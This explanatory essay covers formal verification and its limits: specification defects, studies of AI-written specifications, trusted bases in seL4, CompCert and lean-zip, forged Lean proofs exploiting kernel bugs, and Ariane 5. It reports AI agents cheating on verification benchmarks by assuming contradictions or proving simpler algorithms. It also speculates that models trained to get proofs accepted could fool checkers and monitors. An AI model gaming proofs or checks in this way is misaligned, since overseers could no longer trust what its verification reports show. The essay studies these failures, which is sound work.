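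The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines. Some of these machines went into service before their settings arrived, which made health checks alternately fail and pass on the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. The checks therefore removed working equipment from service and then put it back. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 p.m., and AWS gives 2:20 p.m. as the end of the event, about twelve hours after engineers had restored the DNS records.

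AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and to build tests of the EC2 recovery process.

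## When a program meets its specification but not the intent

Tests, model checkers and proofs all compare a program with a specification, so they can't help if the specification is wrong. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists and writes the specification "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) use this example in *claimcheck* to show how a program can pass a verifier without doing what the person wanted.

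The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but a program that drops duplicates could meet that requirement. Given 3, 1, 3, it would return 1, 3. The specification should therefore require each number to occur equally often in both lists. If the program sorts customer records by city, whoever writes the specification also has to decide whether customers from the same city should stay in their original order.

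People may disagree about which program is right when a request can be read in more than one way. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. Another might remove every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. According to the paper, AI models typically write the first program, even if the user wanted the second.

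Lahiri removes the ambiguity with a postcondition, which states what must hold when a piece of code finishes. For the second reading, the postcondition requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the original list and no other numbers. This rules out 1, 2, 3, 4 but allows 1, 1, 3, 4, because it doesn't limit how often a number can occur in the result. A program could therefore meet this specification for removing duplicates and still return a list that contains a duplicate.

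The argument that code is easy to check holds only if the criterion matches what people want. These examples show how hard that can be to ensure, even for requests of a few words.

### Four defects

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, describe a user's intent as a set containing every program the user would accept. A specification also picks out a set, namely the programs that meet it. Ideally the two sets are the same, but there are several ways they can differ:

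- *Too weak*: the specification allows programs that the user would reject. "The output is in increasing order" allows the program that always returns an empty list.
- *Too strong*: the specification excludes programs that the user would accept. If it requires *strictly* increasing order and the same numbers as the input, no program can meet it, because the list 2, 2 has no strictly increasing arrangement.
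- *Ambiguous*: the description has several readings, and each picks out a different set, as with "remove duplicates".
- *Precise but wrong*: the specification has one clear meaning, but not the one the user had in mind. In an example from Amster and colleagues, the user wants to remove the first element of a list, and the specification describes the list without its last element.

The shop's specification is precise but wrong. It defines the amount due for every total, but the owner wanted the shop to treat gift cards differently, and a program that receives only the total can't do that.

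Some of these defects are easier to notice than others. If a specification is too strong, correct programs fail verification and somebody is likely to ask why. If it is too weak, correct programs pass, so nothing draws attention to the problem. A precise but wrong specification can also go unnoticed if the program's author shared the misunderstanding. Translating an ambiguous description into a formal language removes the ambiguity, but the translator may pick the wrong reading without realizing there was a choice.

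Verifiers can detect some weak specifications automatically. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) ask the verifier to prove that the program's output is the only one the specification allows. Suppose a program returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, but its specification requires only that the result be at least a. If a is 2 and b is 5, the specification allows 5 but also 2, 3 and 1,000, so the proof fails and reveals the weakness.

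This test also rejects some good specifications. For example, if a value occurs twice in a list, a search program may reasonably return either position, so a good specification allows both. And the test can't detect a specification that is precise but wrong if the program has the same mistake. Zeng and colleagues therefore also translate the specification back into English so that the user can confirm it.

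### Where formal checking runs out

Checking a specification means comparing it with something else. If that is another formal description, such as a set of tests or a second specification, it may be wrong too, and checking it requires a third. If it is a description in ordinary language, someone has to interpret it. However many formal descriptions there are, a person eventually has to decide whether one of them matches what they want. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

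Councilman and colleagues likewise note that nobody can test directly whether a program belongs to their set of acceptable programs, because only the user knows what they want, and the user may not be able to read the program. In their example, a request to create a file at a certain location leaves out the file's contents, its owner and who may read it. The user probably has some of these details in mind, while others depend on the machine.

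Factoring avoids this difficulty because everyone already agrees on what a factor is. Sorting numbers comes close, since people who see the program that returns an empty list agree at once that it is wrong. But the people who use a payroll system may not agree on what it should do, and some may change their minds when they see it working.

Comparing one description with another is still useful, because if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Lahiri describes a method that compares a specification with tests. The specification should accept the correct output for each test and reject a slightly changed version of that output. The method exposed an error in a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification, for finding the elements that two lists share, required every element of the result to be in both lists but didn't require the result to include every shared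 element, so an empty list again satisfied it.

Agreement between two descriptions is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both may contain the same mistake. This is especially likely if the same person or AI model wrote them.

Since a person has to make the final comparison, another approach is to make it as easy as possible. Councilman and colleagues built Astrogator, a verification system for Ansible, a language for setting up computers. The user confirms a formal statement written in something close to English, and the system then verifies AI-written programs against it. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. Such statements are easier to design for Ansible than for software in general, because Ansible programs perform a limited range of familiar actions.

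### Two older objections to verification

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) opens with a question that the logician J. Barkley Rosser asks people who offer a precise definition to replace a vague intuition: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?"

De Millo and colleagues mainly argued that mathematicians trust a theorem only after colleagues have read its proof, restated it, generalized the result and used it in other work. Even then, mistakes can survive for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. Formal proofs about programs, they argued, are so long and tedious that nobody wants to read them, so no such community can form around them. They concluded that program verification was "bound to fail", adding that real programs keep changing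 and that many are very complicated to specify.

Readers were divided. Allan Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, wrote to the journal with thanks for the article's explanation of why he shouldn't look for formal proofs of his company's programs. Leslie Lamport also wrote to the journal, and in his account of that *Letter to the Editor* he credits the article with some excellent observations. But he objects that it presented a choice between sensible engineering without any verification and an unrealistic view of verification held only by its most naive supporters, though he concedes there were quite a few of them.

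The argument about unreadable proofs is much weaker now that a computer can check every step of a long formal proof. People have to trust the checker and anything else the proof assumes, but they don't have to read the proof. They do have to read the specification, because no computer can compare it with their intent. The specification for sorting is short enough for colleagues to discuss, restate and correct, much as mathematicians do with a theorem. De Millo and colleagues observe that important theorems tend to have the form "every A is a B", whereas theorems full of conditions, exceptions and special cases rarely attract careful readers. A payroll system's specification is likely to look more like the second kind.

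The philosopher James Fetzer raises a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. He argues that people can prove things about algorithms but not about programs. He concludes that verification can't be a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform, even in theory.

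*Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal that published Fetzer's article, accuses him of misrepresenting the goal of verification as an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019) replies more briefly in *Fetzer* that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is true whatever the program does, a one-step proof shows that the program meets it, so program verification is possible.

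Ladkin's reply answers the claim that nobody can verify any program, but his example shows that people learn little from hearing a program is "verified" if they haven't seen the specification. Fetzer's objection is about the machine, but even a perfect machine would not close the gap between a specification and what people want.

### What verified programs have proved

AI models now write both programs and specifications, and researchers have begun to measure how well the specifications match the requests. Amster and colleagues used 62 textbook programs written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each program has a request in English and a formal specification. The collection also includes altered versions in which the request and the specification no longer match.

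All 182 altered versions that Amster and colleagues used pass Dafny's verifier, so passing it doesn't help distinguish the good specifications from the bad ones. This doesn't show how often verifiers miss such defects in practice, because the collection's makers required every altered version to pass.

Amster and colleagues then tested whether AI models could tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. They used the altered versions, the 62 originals, and 118 rewritten specifications that kept the originals' meaning. They scored each method by macro recall, which here is the average of the share of matching pairs it accepts and the share of mismatched pairs it rejects. A method that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

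| Method | Score on Dafny |
|---|---|
| One call to a model that sees the request and the specification | 84.0% |
| The same call, with a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches | 88.9% |
| Two steps: translate the specification into English, then compare | 93.1% |

The claimcheck tool uses a two-step method. One model translates the specification without seeing the request, so the request can't bias the translation. A second model then compares the translation with the request, without seeing the specification. When Amster and colleagues showed the first model the request, the score fell to 90.1%.

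Even the two-step method accepted about one in 18 of the mismatched Dafny pairs. Most of its advantage came from rejecting fewer good specifications. On theorem statements in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, it scored higher than the single call with the list but caught fewer of the mismatches (88.4% versus 95.9%), so the single call is better there if the main worry is approving a bad specification. With a stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the single call with the list scored 95.6% on Dafny, and adding the translation step didn't improve on this. All the specifications were short, so the results don't show how well either method would work on a large system.

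Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what the verifier proves about AI-written programs in *Verified but Vacuous*. They reproduced a system in which a model writes a program in Dafny and then converts it to Python, and ran it ten times on each of 164 simple problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked properties such as whether the program always finishes, but no general claim about its results. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that used a named definition from the specification.

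About 93% of all attempts produced programs that passed the benchmark's basic tests, so the lack of postconditions doesn't mean the programs were bad. Postconditions may be missing because the system's instructions include an example without one. The example lists expected results, but Dafny assumes these are correct during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

Vempaty and colleagues warn that the 1.9% figure doesn't measure how many of the proofs are empty. For a program that doubles a number, the postcondition "the result is twice the input" is meaningful but uses no named definition. A postcondition that does use one would count towards the 1.9% even if it were true of every result. The 94.7% figure is more informative, because a program without a postcondition has no stated guarantee about its output for the verifier to prove.

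The researchers also have a commercial interest in the comparison. They built VCG, a system that requires each verified component of a program to have at least one postcondition that uses a named definition. The company Emergence AI released one of the benchmarks alongside the paper. But the researchers also report that on two sets of problems in the programming language Rust, 11.48% and 14.82% of VCG's fully verified programs failed hidden tests.

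Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the tests, faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or limits on time and memory. A stricter evaluation tested the specifications more directly, partly by checking that the postcondition rejects known wrong outputs. On the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them also passed this evaluation. So a program can be verified and pass its tests even though its specification is defective.

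### Errors in published specifications

Specifications in published benchmarks also contain errors, even when experts wrote them. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, examined two sets of Lean reference specifications that researchers use to judge AI-written ones. For inputs with known correct outputs, they generated other outputs and checked whether the specification accepted any of them.

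In one benchmark, VERINA, this revealed 13 problems in nine minutes, and a slower comparison using an AI prover brought the total to 16 in 189 entries. In the other, CLEVER, the researchers found 18 problems in 161 entries, one of them in a program rather than a specification. The benchmarks' makers have acknowledged 33 of the 34 problems. In 28 cases the specification was too weak, though this may be partly because the method is especially good at finding weak specifications.

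The method can also miss errors. Feng and colleagues used AI to write their own specifications for VERINA's problems, and the tests missed errors in three of them. These three specifications imposed limits that the problems didn't contain, but every test case happened to fall within those limits. Three other problem descriptions were so vague that Feng's specification and the benchmark's differed but were both defensible.

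Other benchmarks have similar error rates. Zeng and colleagues cite an analysis that found that 10% of the expert-written specifications in a Dafny benchmark were wrong, and their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. Amster and colleagues mention another benchmark, whose makers judged about a tenth of the specifications too weak and a further sixth poorly translated from the original task.

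These specifications describe small, self-contained problems. If one in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that 20 such specifications are all right is about 12%. Engineers who specify flight software presumably take more care than benchmark makers, but their specifications are also much longer.

### Specifications that copy the program's mistakes

An AI model can write a specification by reading the program it is supposed to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested what happens when that program is wrong. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them incorrect. They gave three AI models each program and the problem it was meant to solve, and asked for a formal specification without revealing whether the program was correct.

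If a program is incorrect, a faithful specification should make verification fail. Depending on the model, 24% to 26% of the incorrect programs received a specification that Wang and colleagues' automatic method classified as faithful. The true share is probably higher, because the method couldn't classify many of the more complicated specifications. In a sample of 50 from GPT-5.5, people judged 15 to be faithful, while the automatic method classified only seven as faithful. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made the results worse.

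Some specifications failed in a more dangerous way, by letting an incorrect program pass:

| Model | Incorrect programs that passed, out of 903 | Specification followed the faulty program | Specification was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 69 | 36 | 33 |

For all three models, specifications that followed the faulty program outnumbered those that were merely too weak. When a specification followed the program, the verifier was in effect checking the program against a description of itself, so a match was no evidence that the program solved the problem.

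Feedback from the verifier doesn't reliably fix this. Wang and colleagues let the models revise their specifications over several rounds. For incorrect programs, two of the models produced more successful specifications after revision, but GPT-5.5 produced slightly fewer, down from 256 to 251. A failed verification can mean that the program is wrong or that the specification is. A model revising its specification to pass verification may change a correct specification to fit a faulty program.

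### Specifying less

Programmers can avoid much of this difficulty by checking only part of what they want. For example, almost everyone wants a program never to read outside its own memory, whether it is a sorting program or a web browser. Programmers can specify this property without first deciding what "remove duplicates" means. Many security holes come from breaking this rule, so even a specification that contains nothing else can be valuable.

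De Millo and colleagues predicted that no large program would ever pass an automatic verifier, because every large program is imperfect. The Airbus A340's 132,000 lines of flight control software did pass one, Astrée, but Astrée proved only that the software had no run-time errors. That proof didn't require Airbus's engineers to write a complete description of how an aircraft should respond to its pilot.

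A partial specification leaves out some of what the user wants, but this does no harm if people know what is missing. "The output is in increasing order" is a useful check on a sorting program, since any program that fails it has a bug. But it is a mistake to assume that a program that passes is correct.

Partial specifications can also cover what a particular program is supposed to do. Lahiri recommends starting where people or AI models are most likely to interpret a request differently, and adding more detail if the program has to be especially reliable. He reports that AI-written postconditions caught about one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of faults from large Java projects. That is a useful rate for checks that take little effort to produce, but it leaves most of the bugs undetected.

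### Using examples to find out what people want

Users can often judge an example even if they can't read a formal specification. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, therefore uses examples to clarify what users want. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right.

Suppose a user asks for the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder might show the user an example in which the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2. If the user rejects it, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. The user has clarified the request without having to notice that it was ambiguous about repeats. Examples the user approves also remain as tests for later versions of the program.

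In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, and reported less mental effort. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so it doesn't show how well TiCoder works on large programs with many interacting requirements.

TiCoder's questions also cover only the differences between its candidate programs. If every candidate rests on the same wrong assumption, the user never gets a question about it. For example, if the shop's owner asked for "a tenth off orders of 100 dollars or more", the candidates might round the discount differently, and the owner could get a question about that. But they would probably all give the discount on gift cards, so the owner wouldn't get a question about those.

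## What a machine-checked proof covers and what it assumes

The strongest evidence that a program meets an agreed specification is a machine-checked proof, a formal proof whose every step a computer has checked. The proof serves as a certificate of correctness, which the program alone does not provide.

### How a proof checker works

A formal proof is a sequence of statements. Each one is an axiom, an assumption, or a consequence of earlier statements under a fixed list of rules. One common rule allows the conclusion "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". Part of the proof for the corrected discount program could look like this:

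1. The total is at least 10,000. (*assumed for this case*)
2. If the total is at least 10,000, then the program subtracts a tenth. (*from the program's text*)
3. The program subtracts a tenth. (*from 1 and 2*)

To check line 3, the checker compares line 1 with the first half of line 2, and line 3 with the second half. It needs no information about shops or discounts. The same rules apply to every line, so a checker that works for ten lines also works for ten million, although it takes longer.

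The software that searches for proofs can therefore be large and unreliable, because the checker rejects its mistakes. In Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013, people, search programs and AI models propose proofs, and a small program called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) checks them. A statement in Lean is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So the kernel is a type checker, though its types are much richer than "whole number" or "text". It must also evaluate expressions in some steps, so a short proof can occasionally be slow to check.

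In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the proof has 13 million lines. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take five months. But readers who trust Lean's kernel only have to read the theorem's one-line statement and the definitions it uses.

This is close to the ideal of easy checking, apart from the specification and whatever the proof takes for granted.

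### The trusted base

Everything that a proof takes for granted is its trusted base. For a verified program, this usually includes:

- *the proof checker*, along with its axioms and the machine that runs it
- *the language model*, a formal description of what each instruction in the programming language does
- *the compiler*, which turns the program's text into machine code
- *the runtime*, supporting code that does jobs like reserving memory and reading files
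- *the operating system and hardware*

A fault in the checker can make it accept a false proof. If the fault is in the compiler, the proof is still true of the program's text, but the machine does something else. For example, a compiler that turned "at least" into "more than" would bring back the shop's overcharge at 10,000 cents.

Many products that their makers call verified also contain code that no proof covers, and customers who install them depend on that code too.

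### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel reduced to a few essential jobs such as managing memory and passing messages between programs. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do only what its specification allows. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two. By that measure, proving the program correct cost ten times as much as producing it, although a computer can recheck the finished proof in hours.

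The team stated its assumptions openly. The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct, but an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C code. According to the seL4 project, this works only if the compiler uses moderate optimization. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, says the proof still assumes the correctness of about 600 lines of assembly code, a text form of the processor's own instructions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* also lists the assumptions that the startup code and cache management are correct and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts.

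The project acknowledges that faults may remain in these low-level parts, which people have reviewed by hand. It attributes the gaps to limited resources and argues that all of them are avoidable in theory, since other groups have verified assembly code and hardware management. This argument is convincing for the code but less so for the hardware, because a proof about a processor's design still assumes that the physical chip matches the design. Fetzer's objection that nobody can prove how a physical machine will behave applies here.

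### Testing a verified compiler

Most software proofs assume that the compiler is correct, but compilers have many bugs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe three years of testing with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

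One of them was CompCert, a C compiler whose central stages have a machine-checked proof that they preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found bugs in CompCert's front end, which reads the program's text and had no proof at the time. It found none in the middle stages, where every other compiler had bugs. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers' report that by early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only compiler for which Csmith could not find wrong code, after about six years of processor time.

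This is some of the best evidence for the value of proofs, because the same tool tested verified and unverified code that did the same job. Random testing shows a large difference between CompCert and its competitors, though it can't show that CompCert has no bugs.

### Three verified distributed systems

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

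Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the code that connects the verified parts to the network, the disk and the rest of the machine, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most of the false assumptions concerned a small part of the trusted base, at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a testing toolkit for this boundary that could detect 13 of the bugs automatically.

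### lean-zip

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct without human help. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break a program verified in Lean. The tester removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to an AI agent, so that signs of verification wouldn't lead it to give up early. Overnight, the agent started 16 fuzzers and wrote 48 malicious files. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. They found no memory faults in the verified code but exposed two faults outside it.

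One was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes of memory, and it computed this sum with 64-bit numbers. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest such number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could then read far more data than that into them. A 156-byte ZIP file with a stated content size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes was enough to trigger the fault. This overflow is the same kind of mistake as the one in binary search, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

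The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which nobody had proved anything about. The parser reads the list of contents at the end of a ZIP file. It requested as much memory as was specified in the file, without comparing that amount with the file's actual size. A tiny file specifying several billion gigabytes could therefore crash the program. The ordinary `unzip` program checks for this.

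Even without the parser, the round-trip theorem would cover less than a user might expect. It applies only to files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but an attacker can send any file. Other lean-zip proofs cover parts of the compression format.

The clean result for the verified code is also weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems. The fuzzers tested mainly for crashes and memory faults, and Lean's design prevents most memory faults in any ordinary Lean program, even one with no proofs. The fuzzers hardly tested whether the program decompresses files correctly. CompCert's result is more informative because Csmith tested for wrong output.

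### The forged disproof of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has proved or disproved it. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it.

The disproof was false. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check one part of certain type definitions, so a meaningless expression could get through. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Anyone who can prove a contradiction can prove any statement. The developers posted a fix an hour after the report, and the release notes of Lean (2026) date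 the repaired version to the same day.

nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated fault, which its developers had fixed about a week before the report about Lean. The forged proof had passed an older version. The expression that Lean's kernel never examined was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

A second checker helps because a forger has to defeat both. But a forger who can choose the proof can search for one that exploits faults in both checkers, rather than wait for two rare faults to coincide by chance. Some checkers are also less independent than they look. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* explains that its developers derived it directly from the kernel's code.

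An honest author was unlikely to trigger the fault, because the part of Lean that processes ordinary proofs catches the bad expression. The forger had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. *Lean4Lean* (2024) observes that soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer didn't anticipate an error, so ordinary test suites are likely to miss them too.

AI models are now good at finding such places. According to Lean, the developers fixed another kernel fault on 22 July, three days before Kumar published the disproof, and Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The notes for the Lean release of 10 August list at least three more soundness faults. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes de Moura's comment, "This is going to keep happening." Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all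 in the kernel?* mentions some in Isabelle, which the seL4 team used.

These faults are at least easy to recover from. A proof is a file, so people can run the repaired kernel on all their old proofs and see whether any fail.

Lean users can also choose to add the compiler to the trusted base, using a command that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which is faster. In September 2026 Trail of Bits reported that Lean's definition of a text function and its compiled version gave different results for an extremely large position. They used this mismatch to derive a contradiction, and from it a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list for this one included the compiled code, which would have warned a reader who checked.

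### libcrux

libcrux is a library of cryptographic programs from a company called CE Labs, which advertises it as formally verified. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* sets out a series of faults in libcrux and related CE Labs software. Symbolic Software audits cryptographic software and has written its own implementation of one of the algorithms in libcrux, so it isn't a neutral observer.

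In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures on different machines from the same starting data. Some processors lack an instruction the library uses, so it included unverified replacement code for them. That code passed the wrong arguments, which corrupted everything computed from its results.

Symbolic Software reported four more faults on 3 and 4 February 2026 and added a fifth by 7 March:

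- One program didn't reject an all-zero shared secret, although the standard it followed requires this. An attacker could use the omission to make the resulting keys predictable.
- A message counter wrapped around to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The program would then reuse numbers that must never repeat, which can expose the encrypted text.
- The library accepted signatures in a form that lets an outsider turn one valid signature into another.
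- A step in the wrong place cut the number of possible keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, which is still far too many to search.
- A verified decryption routine correctly reported damaged messages as errors, but the unverified code around it crashed instead of handling the error.

CE Labs corrected the November fault but, according to Symbolic Software, never announced it. Joe Birr-Pixton, an outside programmer, filed the only public advisory, which appeared in December. CE Labs' maintainer asked that the advisory name the internal component containing the fault rather than the libraries people install. Symbolic Software concedes that this was technically accurate but objects that fewer affected users would notice the warning.

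The five later faults were probably missed because nobody had applied verification to the relevant properties. Symbolic Software argues instead that formal verification is not designed to catch faults of this kind, but Astrée checks for overflowing counters, and a proof would have failed if its specification had included the rule about all-zero secrets. Symbolic Software also reports that a wrong specification of multiplication undermines some of libcrux's proofs for code that uses a set of Intel instructions. If so, that fault affected the verified part of libcrux.

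### What AI does to the cost

The main obstacle to proofs has been the work of writing them. Amazon's authorization engine took four person-years of expert work to verify (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*). AI models now do much of this work. People no longer need to write Lean code themselves, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by theorists.

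In one example from a June 2026 talk by the Lean developers, Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify part of a language for financial contracts. The work took 39,000 lines of Lean and 27 working days. The estimate without AI was five to six months, though nobody tested it. Sergey still had to devise the new proof strategies himself.

Benchmarks give a more systematic picture. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Most of the tasks needed only one function. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, set 77 harder tasks from algorithm textbooks, with equivalent specifications in three languages:

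| Share of tasks solved | Dafny | Verus (for Rust) | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash: verifier accepts | 56% | 26% | 9% |
| The same, and the program is the algorithm requested | 40% | 25% | 8% |

The last two rows differ because some models cheated, for example by assuming a contradiction, while others verified a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

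*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) tested AI agents on 43 whole projects with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent had 90 minutes to write each project and prove that it met its specifications. GPT-5.5, on a setting that allows long reasoning, fully solved 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. Ten projects were not solved by any agent.

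GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications. Projects had about 63 specifications each, so if its failures had been spread at random, it would have completed only about one project in 5,000. Its failures were therefore concentrated in a few projects. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a project often depended on the same few missing facts about how its parts fit together.

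In five cases, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to verify. The specifications allowed this because they had no speed requirements.

### Where proofs worked and what they left out

Most of these cases suggest that proofs work for the code they cover. Testers found many faults in the code around CompCert's verified stages and around the verified distributed protocols, but none in the stages or protocols themselves. libcrux is a partial exception, if Symbolic Software is right about the multiplication specification.

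Verifying most of a program doesn't necessarily remove most of the risk for someone who uses the whole product. lean-zip's parser handles a stranger's file before any verified code does, and libcrux's wrong keys were useless however good the proofs of its other parts were. An attacker can also target the unverified parts directly.

Both views fit the evidence, since one concerns the verified part and the other the product. A proof helps the product most when the unverified part is small and the product's makers state exactly what that part contains. Fonseca and colleagues could automate their tests because the faults clustered at a known boundary. Testers can use seL4's list of assumptions as a similar guide, but not a "formally verified" label on a whole library.

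Faults in proof checkers also matter more than they used to. Mathematicians who used the checkers generally wanted a true proof, so faults that only a deliberate forger could exploit did little harm. Training an AI model to get proofs accepted rewards it for exploiting such faults. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* warns that a model trained in this way to defeat both the kernel and the systems monitoring it could probably fool many people too. That is speculation, but there are early signs of the behavior. In Vero, the grader rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's remaining specifications because the agent had cheated.

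A proof also applies only to the verified version of the program. The seL4 project warns that some of its proved properties are not available on every platform and configuration. A customer who chooses different settings may run much the same code without the same guarantee.

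## Programs whose effects depend on where they run

Many programs depend not only on their input but also on the machine's hardware and clock, the software libraries installed on it, how busy it is, and the systems and people connected to it. Tests and proofs usually treat a program's result as depending only on its input. Programmers seldom list the other factors as inputs, so they often go untested.

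Suppose the shop limits its discount to one weekend, and the program reads the computer's clock to check whether it is the weekend. The programmer tests it on a laptop that keeps New York time. If the server keeps London time, the shop's New York customers will see the discount start and end five hours early. Or suppose a clean-up program deletes old orders from "the orders database". That name refers to a practice copy on the laptop and to the real records on the server, so nobody can tell from the program's text which orders it will delete.

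What a program does can depend on its environment as well as its input, so testing every input in one environment shows only that the program is correct in that environment. A proof can cover every environment that meets certain assumptions, but anyone relying on it in a new environment has to show that the assumptions hold there. Because the assumptions are about the world outside the program, they can become false without anyone changing the program. Trying every environment is no more practical than trying every input, since just 20 features with two settings each give over a million combinations.

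### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One part of the software aligned the sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

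The alignment code converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The conversion caused an error, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way about a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

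Engineers had analyzed every operation that could cause this kind of error, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the processor's workload was limited to 80%, and because they reasoned that these values either had physical limits or left a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal velocity value on Ariane 4. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in the analysis, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

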